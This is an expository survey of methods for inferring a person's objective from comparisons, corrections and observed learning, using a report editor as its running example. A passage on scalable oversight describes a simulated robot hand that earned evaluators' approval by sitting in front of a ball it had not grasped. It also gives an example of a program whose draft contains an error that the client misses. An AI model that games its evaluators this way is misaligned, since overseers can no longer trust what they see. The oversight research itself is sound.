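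At each time step $k$, the controller adds a small trial change to the current setting $u_k$, in a random direction $v_k$ and of size $\delta$. The person then says whether conditions are better or worse than a moment ago, and the controller updates the setting:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \frac{\eta}{2\delta}\,s_k v_k.$$

Here $s_k$ is $+1$ for "better" and $-1$ for "worse", and $\eta$ controls the step size. If the person answers "better" after a trial increase in temperature, the setting goes up a little, and otherwise it goes down. The person experiences only one new condition per step, whereas earlier methods of this type needed two.

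The answers don't always have to be correct. Under the model, people are more likely to pick the better of two conditions when the difference between them is larger. This is useful because near the ideal the answers are close to random and the steps tend to cancel out. The average step therefore shrinks as the setting approaches the ideal, even though every step has the same length.

The paper proves that the system's state stays bounded on average, and that the setting's expected squared distance from the ideal shrinks by a constant factor per step until only a residual error remains. That error depends on how quickly the system settles and on the size of the trial changes. The proof assumes that the system settles fast enough under any fixed setting, that the objective's curvature is at least some fixed positive amount everywhere, and that its slope never exceeds a limit. The last two assumptions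 conflict over an unlimited range, because the minimum curvature makes the slope keep growing with distance from the ideal, so the guarantee can only hold within a bounded range of settings.

Both tests were simulations. In the first, the controller eventually did about as well as a version that knew where the system would settle, but it overshot more when the system was slow. The second modelled a building and an occupant typing in a T-shirt and sweatpants, and used a standard formula for thermal discomfort to generate the occupant's answers. With careful tuning, the controller settled near the best temperature without much overshoot. The formula doesn't meet the paper's curvature assumption, so the method can apparently work in some cases the proof doesn't cover. Neither test shows whether a real occupant would put up with a question at every time step.

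The two procedures suit different clients. The cutting method uses carefully chosen questions and needs every answer to be correct, while the controller uses random questions and can recover from a wrong answer in a few later steps.

### Asking for rates of exchange

A much older method requires a more detailed answer to each question. *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, 1972) presented a method for managers who had to balance several criteria but couldn't write down an objective, and applied it to running a university department. The method adapts the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which normally calculates the gradient from a formula, by having the decision maker supply the gradient as marginal rates of substitution between the criteria.

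Suppose the editor can produce anything from 200 to 1,200 words at levels 2 to 8. At $(10, 5)$, the original client says they would accept 50 extra words for each level dropped. Because the client wants both numbers to fall, this rate gives the gradient's direction, $(-2, -1)$. The editor then finds the draft furthest in that direction, which has 200 words at level 2. Choosing it would assume that the client's rate is the same everywhere, and it is usually not the best draft to send, so the editor shows the client several drafts on the line between the present one and that extreme, and the client picks the best.

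The best point on this line has about 584 words at level 3.4. It scores −0.2 on the client's objective, compared with −20 for the original draft. One rate and one choice have produced most of the needed improvement. The next round starts from the new draft with a new rate.

The method needs so few rounds because each answer contains a number. But a client who can easily say whether they would accept 40 extra words may not know that their limit is 50. With ten attributes, they would have to give nine such numbers in every round.

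### Where following requests fails

These methods can end in the wrong place if the objective has several peaks. Take the earlier client who would be content with the full 1,000 words but delighted with a 200-word summary, and suppose that 600 words is the worst length in between. An editor who starts bisection at 500 words is asked for a shorter draft and reaches the summary, while one who starts at 700 is asked for a longer draft and ends up back at about 1,000.

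Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, designed a method for objectives that may have several peaks. A person ranks random variations on the current state, and the method moves in the average direction from the worse ones to the better ones. It is guaranteed only to approach a state where the gradient is zero, which could be a lower peak. In a test on generated images, the rankings led to more realistic fingers in one image and the orange juice requested in the prompt in another. But the researchers ranked the images themselves, so the test shows little about how the method would work for other people. An editor who suspects a second peak can run the search from two very different drafts and ask the client to compare the results.

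Mistakes do the most damage to methods that permanently discard drafts, as they did when the editor was halving a range of angles. If the client mistakenly says "shorter" to the 500-word draft, nine correct answers then lead to a draft of about 500 words. If each answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only 11% of the time. Asking every question nine times and taking the majority answer raises this to 82%, but requires 90 answers. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, so repeating a question won't help if the client has misread the brief and gives the same wrong answer each time.

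Requests that fit no objective are sometimes less harmful than mistakes. The client with a twist of $k = 0.5$ has no consistent ranking to learn, and their small improvements could lead an editor in circles. Yet at every draft, this client's preferred direction is only about 14° off the direction of their ideal, which is 600 words at level 3. If the editor knows the preferred direction exactly, no cut discards the ideal, and the search finds it.

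Karabag and colleagues warn that so many questions may overwhelm people. Putting several questions in one message reduces delays, but the client still has to answer as many in total. Saha, Feldman and colleagues (2023) show in *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* that asking about $m$ pairs at once can divide the number of rounds by $m$, as long as $m$ is no larger than the number of attributes. Picking a single favourite out of $m$ drafts is easier for the client, but it reduces the number of rounds only by a factor of about $\log m$.

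A full ranking is more informative than a single favourite. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, ranking 10 options led to faster progress than picking the best of 100. They leave the question of how many options a person can comfortably rank to experiments with people. They also point out that the options must differ enough for a person to tell them apart, even though smaller differences would give a more accurate direction.

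The ideal can also move during the search. Suppose the client has said "longer" at 500 words and "shorter" at 750, and then learns that the text has to fit on a slide, so the ideal is now 200. The editor will hear "shorter" every time after that and settle at 500. Showing the client a draft just outside the final range would reveal the problem. An editor who keeps no range and moves 50 words in the requested direction each time can follow the change, but needs eight rounds to get from 600 words to 200.

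Simonetto, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Optimization with User's Feedback*, study a case in which the optimum moves for a known reason. In their example, software sets the distances between vehicles in a convoy. The best distances depend on engineering costs, which change over time but are known, and on passengers' comfort, which the software has to learn about. The method estimates comfort from passengers' ratings, which may contain errors. When the costs change, it can calculate new distances from what it has already learned, although it always lags somewhat behind the true optimum. To do this, it has to learn the passengers' objective, a step that bisection and the cutting methods avoid.

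### When the ideal draft becomes unavailable

An editor who has followed the client's requests to the end has a draft the client likes. If the assumptions hold, the editor also has good reason to think no other draft is much better. But the editor may not know what to send instead if the current draft becomes unavailable.

Two clients could give the same ten answers in bisection and both end at 600 words. For the first, an extra word is as bad as a missing one. For the second, an extra word is ten times as bad as a missing one because the page is nearly full. If a new template allows only 300 or 700 words, the first client will want 700 and the second 300, but we couldn't predict this difference from their ten answers.

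An added penalty causes the same difficulty. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* notes that comparisons don't determine how an objective trades off against one. Suppose one client has the original objective $U$ and another has $10U$, so they agree about every pair of drafts. If a translator then charges a fee that lowers each client's objective by 2 points per 100 words, the first client's best length falls to 500 words and the second's only to 590.

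With several attributes, the answers given along the way can contain some of the missing information. The two clients from the beginning both want 600 words at level 3, but they weight length and technical level in opposite ways. At 1,000 words and level 5, the first would accept 12.5 extra words per level dropped, and the second would accept 200. An editor who knew that both objectives were quadratic and had recorded those rates could work out which substitute each client would prefer. Karabag and colleagues mention as an advantage that their method doesn't need to store people's answers, which could leak. But an editor who deletes the answers loses the evidence needed to choose a substitute.

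## Fitting an objective to a sequence of corrections

An editor can try to infer a client's objective from a record of the client's requests, but many objectives fit any finite list of requests. The usual remedy is to assume that the objective has a known form with a few unknown numbers. Each request then limits what those numbers can be, and with enough requests the editor can solve for them.

### Three unknowns, three requests

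Suppose the editor assumes that the client's objective is

$$U(L,T) = -(L-a)^2 - w(T-b)^2.$$

The ideal report has length $a$ and technical level $b$, and $w$ is how much the technical level matters compared with length. The form assumes that the two attributes don't interact. Small trades at a draft reveal only the direction of the gradient, which amounts to a ratio between its two entries:

$$r = \frac{\text{T-component}}{\text{L-component}} = \frac{w(T-b)}{L-a}.$$

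Take Ben, whose ideal is 800 words at level 6, and suppose the editor shows him three drafts.

| Draft | Ben's request | $r$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words, level 5 | Shorter, more technical | −0.5 | $w(5-b) = -0.5(10-a)$ |
| 400 words, level 5 | Longer, slightly more technical | 0.25 | $w(5-b) = 0.25(4-a)$ |
| 1,000 words, level 9 | Shorter, much less technical | 1.5 | $w(9-b) = 1.5(10-a)$ |

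The left-hand sides of the top two equations are the same, so $-0.5(10-a) = 0.25(4-a)$, which gives $a = 8$. Then $w(5-b) = -1$ and $w(9-b) = 3$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $4w = 4$, so $w = 1$ and $b = 6$, and the editor now has Ben's ideal and his whole ranking.

The ratios would be the same if the objective had its lowest point, rather than its highest, at 800 words and level 6. We know it is the highest because Ben's requests for "shorter" and "longer" move towards it from both sides.

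Three requests about the 1,000-word draft at level 5 would just give the top equation three times. Ideals of 800 words at level 6 with $w = 1$, 600 words at level 7 with $w = 1$, and 200 words at level 6 with $w = 4$ all satisfy it. Requests about three drafts of different lengths, all at level 5, would not be enough either. The editor would learn that $a = 8$ and $w(5-b) = -1$, which fits both an ideal level of 6 with $w = 1$ and an ideal level of 7 with $w = 0.5$.

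It also helps if the drafts are far apart in length. Suppose Ben misjudges his rate at the 1,000-word draft and the editor records −0.4 instead of −0.5. With the drafts in the table, the estimated ideal length moves from 800 words to about 770. If the second draft had 1,100 words instead of 400, the same error would move the estimate to 500.

Three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution, even if the assumed form is wrong. A fourth draft provides a check. At 600 words and level 8, the fitted objective predicts a ratio of −1. If Ben's answer is very different, either he has made a mistake or the assumed form doesn't fit his preferences.

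The same approach works for any objective that is a weighted sum of known features. Apart from a constant, Ben's objective is

$$16L - L^2 + 12T - T^2,$$

so its features are $L$, $L^2$, $T$ and $T^2$, and its weights are 16, −1, 12 and −1. Researchers who build learning systems usually start from a sum like this, written $\theta\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ the weights. Four weights with an unknown overall scale leave three numbers to find, which is why three drafts were enough.

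### Learning from improved versions

Clients seldom give exact rates of exchange, but they often send back a draft with changes. In *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed a simple way to learn from such changes. They named it coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012).

In each round $t$, the system gets a job $x_t$ and offers the option $y_t$ that scores highest under its current weights. The user responds with an option $\bar y_t$ that is somewhat better, though it needn't be the best one. The system then adds the difference in features to its weights:

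$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t).$$

Suppose the features are pages of charts and pages of examples. If the editor sends a report with 3 pages of charts and 1 of examples, and the client returns it with 2 of each, the weight on charts falls by 1 and the weight on examples rises by 1. The editor uses the new weights for the next report, which may be on another subject.

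How fast this works depends on how much the user improves each option. Feedback is $\alpha$-informative if

$$U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t) \ge \alpha\,\bigl(U(y_t^*) - U(y_t)\bigr) - \xi_t,$$

where $y_t^*$ is the best available option, $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $\xi_t$ allows for mistakes. Ben's objective gives −5 to the 1,000-word draft at level 5 and 0 to his ideal. If he cuts the draft to 900 words and leaves the level alone, the score rises to −2. He has closed 3 of the 5 points, so this edit satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0.6$ and no allowance for mistakes.

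The system's regret in a round is the gap between the best option and the one it offered. After $N$ rounds, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\|\theta^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ contains the user's true weights and $R$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector. If $R$ and $\|\theta^*\|$ are both 1 and the user always closes at least half the gap, the average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 400, compared with a largest possible regret of 2 in a single round.

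The proof is short. The system offered the option that scored highest under its current weights, so the user's version can't score higher. Each update therefore has a zero or negative dot product with the current weights, so the length of the weight vector grows no faster than $2R\sqrt{N}$. But the dot product of the system's weights with the true weights grows in every round by exactly the amount the user gained. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the user's total gain is at most $2R\sqrt{N}\,\|\theta^*\|$. Since the user closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap each time, the total gap is at most $1/\alpha$ times this bound.

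No algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $1/\sqrt{N}$ in general. In the example that proves this, every round involves a new feature, so earlier corrections don't help.

An improved version can be built from the user's clicks, so the user doesn't have to write it. In a study of 16 students who used Google to answer ten questions, Shivaswamy and Joachims moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Based on five assessors' ratings, the new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. This also held when the experimenters had secretly reversed Google's top ten results.

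The tests of the learning rule used simulated users. Regret fell towards zero when their feedback came from a weighted sum of the features, but levelled off above zero when it came from people's actual ratings of web pages, which no weighted sum fits exactly.

A low regret doesn't mean that the weights are right, since quite different weights can lead to the same options.

### Pushing a robot's arm

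*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied coactive learning to the paths robots take when moving objects. Users improved a path, and the robot did better on later attempts. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, wanted the robot to learn before it finished the movement.

In an example from Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot carries someone's coffee mug too high above the table, and the person pushes its arm down. Robots normally treat a push as a disturbance, so they give way and then return to the planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

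A push lasts only a moment, so the robot first has to guess what the person wanted for the rest of the movement. It bends its planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push and smooths the change over the remaining time, which gives an intended path $\xi_H$. It then updates its weights and plans a new path:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr).$$

$\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If the intended path is closer to the table, the weight on closeness rises and the mug stays lower.

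This is the coactive rule with a step size, but derived differently. The paper assumes that people are more likely to make a correction if it improves the robot's path a lot for little effort. It also assumes that the true weights are probably near the robot's initial guess. With some approximations, the most probable weights are then the initial guess plus $\eta$ times the sum of the feature differences so far.

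In the user study, ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a robot arm carrying a cup so that it would keep the cup upright, hold it closer to the table, or steer it away from a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from the corrections and twice with one that yielded to them without learning. With the learning robot, participants pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's movements were closer to the target. All three differences were statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other, but they didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict.

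However, the experimenters chose the goals and showed them to the participants, so the study didn't test whether the robot could infer someone's own preferences. The robot also had only two features to consider in each task, and one of them was always the feature that needed correcting.

With more features, a push can change something the person didn't mean to change. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) found in simulations that a robot did better with clumsy users if it updated only one feature's weight per correction. When it updated all of them, it unlearned things it already had right, and the user had to correct it again. An editor runs the same risk if a client deletes a rambling paragraph that contains the only chart, because the editor might wrongly conclude that the client dislikes charts.

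Several corrections can also be related. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for interpreting each physical correction in isolation, and instead learns from the whole sequence. For example, a client might move a chart to page one and then cut the introduction to make room for it. The cut alone would suggest that the client prefers shorter introductions.

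### Using only the direction

The coactive rule relies on the size of a correction, and people can easily correct too far. Ben is right to ask for "shorter" whether a draft at level 6 has 900 words or 820. But he gains from any cut of less than 200 words if the draft has 900, and only from cuts of less than 40 if it has 820.

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) therefore ignores the size of a correction. It assumes only that a small step in the correction's direction improves the robot's motion, which is the same condition as $\nabla U(x)\cdot v > 0$. When the objective is a weighted sum of features, this condition is a linear inequality in the weights. For example, if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights on $L$ and $L^2$, with $L$ in hundreds of words, the request "shorter" at 1,000 words means that $\theta_1 + 20\,\theta_2 < 0$.

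The method is a cutting-plane search like the one for an ideal draft, but it cuts a region of possible weights instead of drafts. The robot picks weights near the centre of the region and carries out the motion that is best under them. If those weights were right, nobody could improve the motion, so any correction rules them out, and the boundary of the cut passes through them. With $q$ weights, each cut removes at least $1/q$ of the region's volume. For four weights known to lie between 0 and 5, at most 55 corrections shrink the region to the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2.

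A small volume doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, because a long, thin region can also have one. In pendulum simulations, the method still found the true weights. The coactive rule found an equally good motion but settled on the wrong weights in two of the three tests. With the largest corrections, the coactive rule's performance also suddenly worsened near the end, which Jin and colleagues attribute to overcorrection.

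In another experiment, 17 volunteers used a keyboard to teach two simulated robots, steering an arm around an obstacle and a drone through a gate.

| | Directional method | Coactive-style method |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Drone: corrections per success | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The arm's objective had five weights and the drone's had seven, and three or four inequalities can't determine that many weights. The volunteers succeeded so quickly because many different objectives lead to a path that avoids the obstacle. The study is therefore good evidence that people can easily get the behaviour they want by giving directions, but not that the robot learns their objective.

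### Watching someone improve

An observer who receives no corrections may still be able to learn an objective by watching someone else make them. Suppose Ben revises the report himself, and each revision moves the draft by a tenth of his gradient. The draft goes from 1,000 words at level 5 to 960 words at level 5.2, and then to 928 words at level 5.36.

An observer who knows the factor of a tenth can calculate that Ben's gradient was $(-4, 2)$ at the start and $(-3.2, 1.6)$ after the first revision. For both attributes, the slope shrank by 2 for each unit the draft moved. At that rate, both slopes will reach zero at 800 words and level 6. Finding Ben's ideal took two steps rather than three requests because each step has a size as well as a direction.

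*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses this idea to infer the goals of software agents. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers a reward (an objective that adds up over time) from an expert's behaviour. In 2019, Jacq and colleagues had proposed inferring it from a learner who is still improving. A learner also reveals more about the reward. For example, an expert driver rarely gets into the dangerous situations that a beginner has to get out of.

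The learner's behaviour depends on a list of numbers $p$, which determine how likely each action is in each situation. The matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in each of these numbers would change the total amount of each feature the learner can expect. If the learner always moves in the direction that raises its reward fastest, then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\, J_t\,\theta.$$

The observer knows everything in this equation except the weights $\theta$. With $m$ steps, and $\Delta_t = p_{t+1} - p_t$, the weights that fit best in the least-squares sense are

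$$\hat\theta = \Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{m}\eta_t^2\, J_t^\top J_t\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\eta_t\, J_t^\top\Delta_t.$$

This formula requires the matrix in brackets to have an inverse. Ramponi and colleagues guarantee this by requiring the sum of the matrices $\eta_t J_t$ to have full rank. A weaker condition is sufficient, which is that any change in the weights would alter at least one observed step. Ben's two steps meet this condition, but his first step alone would not, because it gives the observer only two equations for four weights.

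In practice, the observer has to estimate $J_t$ from a limited number of runs. With $n$ runs per step, $d$ numbers in $p$ and $q$ features, the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right).$$

$M$ bounds the size of the matrices, $\delta$ bounds the chance of failure, and $\lambda$ measures how far the estimated matrices are from failing the rank condition. For a given $\lambda$, watching more steps shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The second term shrinks only with more runs per step, because errors in $J_t$ bias the estimate however many steps are watched.

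The full algorithm, LOGEL, doesn't require $p$ or the step sizes as inputs. It estimates $p$ at each stage from the learner's actions, then alternates between finding the best weights for the current step sizes and the best step sizes for the current weights.

The first experiments used a small grid world with five kinds of area, each with its own reward. LOGEL needed only one step to recover the weights when the estimates of $J_t$ were good and several when they were poor, but the bias in the error bound didn't seem to matter. LOGEL also recovered the weights from learners that used three other learning methods, although they broke its main assumption. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with one of the four learners and needed more steps than LOGEL with two others.

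In two simulated robot tasks, LOGEL found rewards that another agent could learn from, though that agent learned slowly in one task. The older method failed in the other.

A preliminary test with a simulated car at a crossroads had a less convincing result.

| | Time | Jerky driving | Harsh braking | Crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.9980 |
| Recovered weight | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0 | 0.9424 |

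Crashing dominates both sets of weights, and the paper calls them quite similar. But relative to a crash, the recovered weights make lost time about 25 times as important as the true weights do. A car that followed the recovered weights might take more risks to save a few seconds.

### When the step size is unknown

An observer who doesn't know that Ben moves by a tenth of his gradient each time can't tell whether he has strong preferences and a small step size or weak preferences and a large one. Doubling all the weights and halving all the step sizes leaves the predicted revisions unchanged, since only their product appears in the equation. For this reason, Ramponi and colleagues rescale both sets of weights before comparing them.

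The missing scale doesn't affect Ben's ranking or his ideal, as long as the step size stays the same. Each of his revisions is a fifth smaller than the last, so the observer can still calculate that they will add up to 200 words and one level.

If the step size can change from one revision to the next, the observer can infer less. Ben's revisions all lie on a straight line towards his ideal, so the observer can tell that he gives both attributes equal weight and that his ideal is somewhere on the line. But the shrinking steps could mean that he is close to his ideal, or only that he has become more cautious.

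*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) avoids the difficulty by assuming that the step size is small and known to the observer. Jin and colleagues fix the scale by including a known penalty for ending in the wrong place in their robot's objective, so each correction gives information about the unknown weights relative to that penalty. The penalty provides a known amount for comparison, like the £20 in "Would you pay £20 to have 100 words cut?"

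### Learners who never choose the worse option

Real people may not improve by following a gradient. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions.

Their first model assumes only that the learner's average regret eventually falls to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's last choice was the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret exceeds the learner's by at most 1 over any number of rounds. But the observer can't learn how the other options compare. A client who orders a one-page summary every time might love summaries or might not care about the format, and would have zero regret either way.

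In the second model, the learner still sometimes chooses worse options, but less often the worse they are. The probability of choosing option $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is the learner's current estimate of its reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the learner picks the option it rates highest. Suppose the learner is a client who orders summaries 60% of the time, full reports 30% and slides 10%. If $\beta = 1$, the client's estimated reward is higher for summaries than for full reports by $\log(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.69$, and higher for full reports than for slides by $\log(0.3/0.1) \approx 1.10$.

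Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the true rewards if the learner's own estimates improve fast enough and every option keeps a reasonable chance of being chosen. But the observer has to know $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 2, both differences would be half as large, so the scale is again unknown without outside information.

### Features that change together

All these methods have trouble separating features that never vary independently. Suppose every chart in a client's reports comes with a caption. The client values a chart at 3 and a caption at −1, so each pair is worth 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the client's corrections equally well.

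LOGEL's formula then has no unique solution, and close to that point $\lambda$ is near zero and the error bound is very large. Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty for large weights, which always produces an answer. Here it would give charts and captions a weight of 1 each. The coactive rule also keeps the two weights equal if they both start at zero, because every correction changes them by the same amount. The directional method leaves a long, thin region of possible weights.

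The equal weights work well as long as charts keep their captions. If a new template makes captions optional, the editor will keep them all, even though the client would prefer none. The editor could prevent this by asking the client beforehand about one report with a chart and no caption. More corrections to the old kind of report wouldn't prevent it.

The answer to a question like that can go into the same calculation as the corrections. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) treats both as choices from a set of options, made approximately in line with the person's objective. In a simulation, Milli combined physical corrections with comparisons between paths and a rough objective written by hand. The observer has to know what options the person had. If a client who returns a 900-word draft could easily have produced any length, 900 words is probably close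 to the ideal. But if the client only had time to delete a paragraph, the edit shows little more than a request for "shorter" would. Coactive learning doesn't have to choose between these readings, because it needs the returned draft to be better, not ideal. But it assumes that the list of features is complete, as *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out, so it can't learn that a client cares about captions if captions aren't on the list.

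## Why people's requests can differ from their overall preferences

The methods for fitting an objective assume that, except for occasional mistakes, a client who asks for a shorter report would be better off with one. If the mistakes are random, more answers will average them out. But requests also differ from preferences in systematic ways, which repeating the question doesn't correct.

### Asking only for what seems possible

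Suppose a client wants a report to be as short as possible but believes the funder rejects anything under 900 words, so the client asks for 900. An editor who doesn't know about the funder will assume that 900 words is the client's ideal length and will stick to it even if the funder drops the rule.

The editor could also make a worse mistake by misjudging which options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

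The robot assumes that a person chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, the same rule the observer used for the client who ordered summaries, full reports and slides. These probabilities must add up to 1 over the options on the robot's list, so a wrong list changes what the robot infers from a choice.

Suppose a client can either keep a report at 1,000 words or ask for 900, and asks for 900. The editor wrongly assumes that the client could also have asked for 500 or 200, and leaves 1,000 off the list of options because the client asked for a change. The editor starts with even odds between two objectives, one that scores a report a point lower for every extra 100 words and one that scores it a point higher, and sets $\beta = 1$. With the client's real options, the request favours the first objective, under which shorter is better, by 2.7 to 1. With the editor's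 list, it favours the second by about 1,130 to 1, because 900 is the longest option on the list.

Freedman and colleagues found such reversals in simulations where a robot learned from a person's routes across a grid with patches of lava. They measured the robot's loss, which is how much worse it did than it would have with the right list of the person's options. The median loss was zero, so a wrong list often did no harm. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list had all the person's options plus a better one the person didn't have, and 2.06 when it had the better one but lacked some of the person's options. In the second case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, just as 900 words is the worst option on the editor's list.

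One suggestion is to err towards a long list. Adding 1,000 words to the editor's list lowers the odds from 1,130:1 to about 310:1. This helps, but the editor still reaches the wrong conclusion. Asking the client why they chose 900 would be better.

### Misjudging the present state

A request also depends on what the person thinks the current state is. If the draft is at $x$ but the client believes it is at $\hat{x}$, a request for direction $v$ shows that $\nabla U(\hat{x}) \cdot v > 0$, which may not hold at $x$. Suppose a client wants 1,200 words and has a double-spaced draft of 1,000. If they guess from the number of pages that it has 1,500 words, they will ask for cuts, and making them will move the draft further from their ideal.

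Americans make a much larger error about foreign aid. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) reports that Americans typically estimate its share of the federal budget at 20% to 25% and typically prefer a share of about 10%. The real share is about 1% or less. A person with those views would ask for cuts, and an observer who knew the real share but not the person's estimate would conclude that the person wanted less than 1%. Yet in the Program for Public Consultation's *Foreign Aid 2025* (2025), 89% of respondents said the government should spend at least 1%. In KFF polling, the share who thought the country spent too much on foreign aid fell from 58% to 34% after people heard the true figure.

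The preferred share of 10% may not be a real ideal point either. People who wanted 10% and learned that the figure was 1% should ask for a large increase. But Goldberg and Woodworth report that most people who stopped saying "too much" switched to "about right" rather than "too little". Perhaps these people had lower targets than most, or had set their target as a fraction of what they thought the government spent. In 2025, 62% of the Republicans who had first said "too much" still said so after hearing the true share, as did 34% of the Democrats. The mistaken belief therefore explains only some of the requests for cuts.

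### Mistaken beliefs about what a system has done

People can also be wrong about the work they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that takes their approval at face value learns that people want the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose interpreting the approval as a response to what the evaluators believed they saw, which was a grasp.

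In their belief model, a person judges behaviour by its features and gives each feature a weight. Let $R$ be the list of weights, $\lambda(\xi)$ the true strength of each feature in behaviour $\xi$, and $\epsilon(o)$ the strengths that the person believes in after seeing observation $o$. The true value of the behaviour and the score that the person gives are

$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(o) = \epsilon(o) \cdot R.$$

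The observer knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, collects the scores, and has to work out $R$.

Suppose a program shortens the client's report and sometimes introduces factual errors. The client scores three drafts but overlooks the error in draft A.

| Draft | Hundreds of words saved | Errors | Errors the client sees | Client's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
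| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Let $s$ be the weight on each hundred words saved and $e$ the weight on each error. An observer who assumes that the client saw everything gets $2s + e = 2$ and $s = 1$ from drafts A and B, so $e = 0$, and the client appears to this observer not to care about errors. An observer who correctly models the client's beliefs gets $2s = 2$ and $s = 1$ from the same drafts, which leaves $e$ unknown. Draft C then gives $s + e = -4$, so $e = -5$. Draft A is therefore worth −3 to the client, even though the client rated it 2.

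To describe what remains unknown in general, Lang and Forré write $\Lambda$ for the map from weights to true values, $\mathcal{E}$ for the map from weights to scores, and $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of weights that the observer considers possible. The ambiguity is then

$$\Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V}).$$

Here $\ker \mathcal{E}$ contains every change to the weights that leaves all the scores the same. With only drafts A and B, it contains every change to $e$. The ambiguity is the set of differences these changes would make to the true values.

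Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ambiguity is zero. A model is complete whenever every true list of features is a weighted sum of lists the person has believed at some point. Draft A's true list, $(2, 1)$, is the sum of the lists the client believed for B, $(1, 0)$, and C, $(1, 1)$. Adding the scores for B and C gives −3 again, and the observer doesn't have to solve for the weights. The client can therefore miss some errors without making their preferences ambiguous, as long as they notice others and the observer knows which ones they missed. If the client never notices any errors, their scores are just as consistent with liking errors as with disliking them.

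Outside knowledge can replace some of the feedback. In one example, an observer can work out how much a child likes each of four story features from the child's scores for four stories. Scores for three stories are enough if the observer already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

It is hard to know what the person believes. The observer can use a substitute belief model if it is complete and can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the real one allows. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a capable AI model. Its internal representations would serve as the features, and a version prompted to think like a typical evaluator would supply the beliefs. They call simulating human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it. The theory also assumes exact scores and objectives that are linear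 in the features.

### Overstating in order to bargain

A client who expects the editor to meet them halfway has a reason to ask for a bigger cut than they want. If the editor will choose the average of the current 1,000 words and the requested length, a client who wants 600 words should ask for 200.

With several people, the exaggeration can go much further. Suppose the original client, who wants 600 words, has to share a report with Ben, who wants 800. They agree on the technical level, and the editor will average the lengths they name, which can be anything from 0 to 2,000. If the client says 600, Ben can get his 800 by saying 1,000. The client will then name a lower number and Ben a higher one, until the client is at 0 and Ben is at 1,600. Ben is satisfied because the average is 800, and the client can't go below 0.

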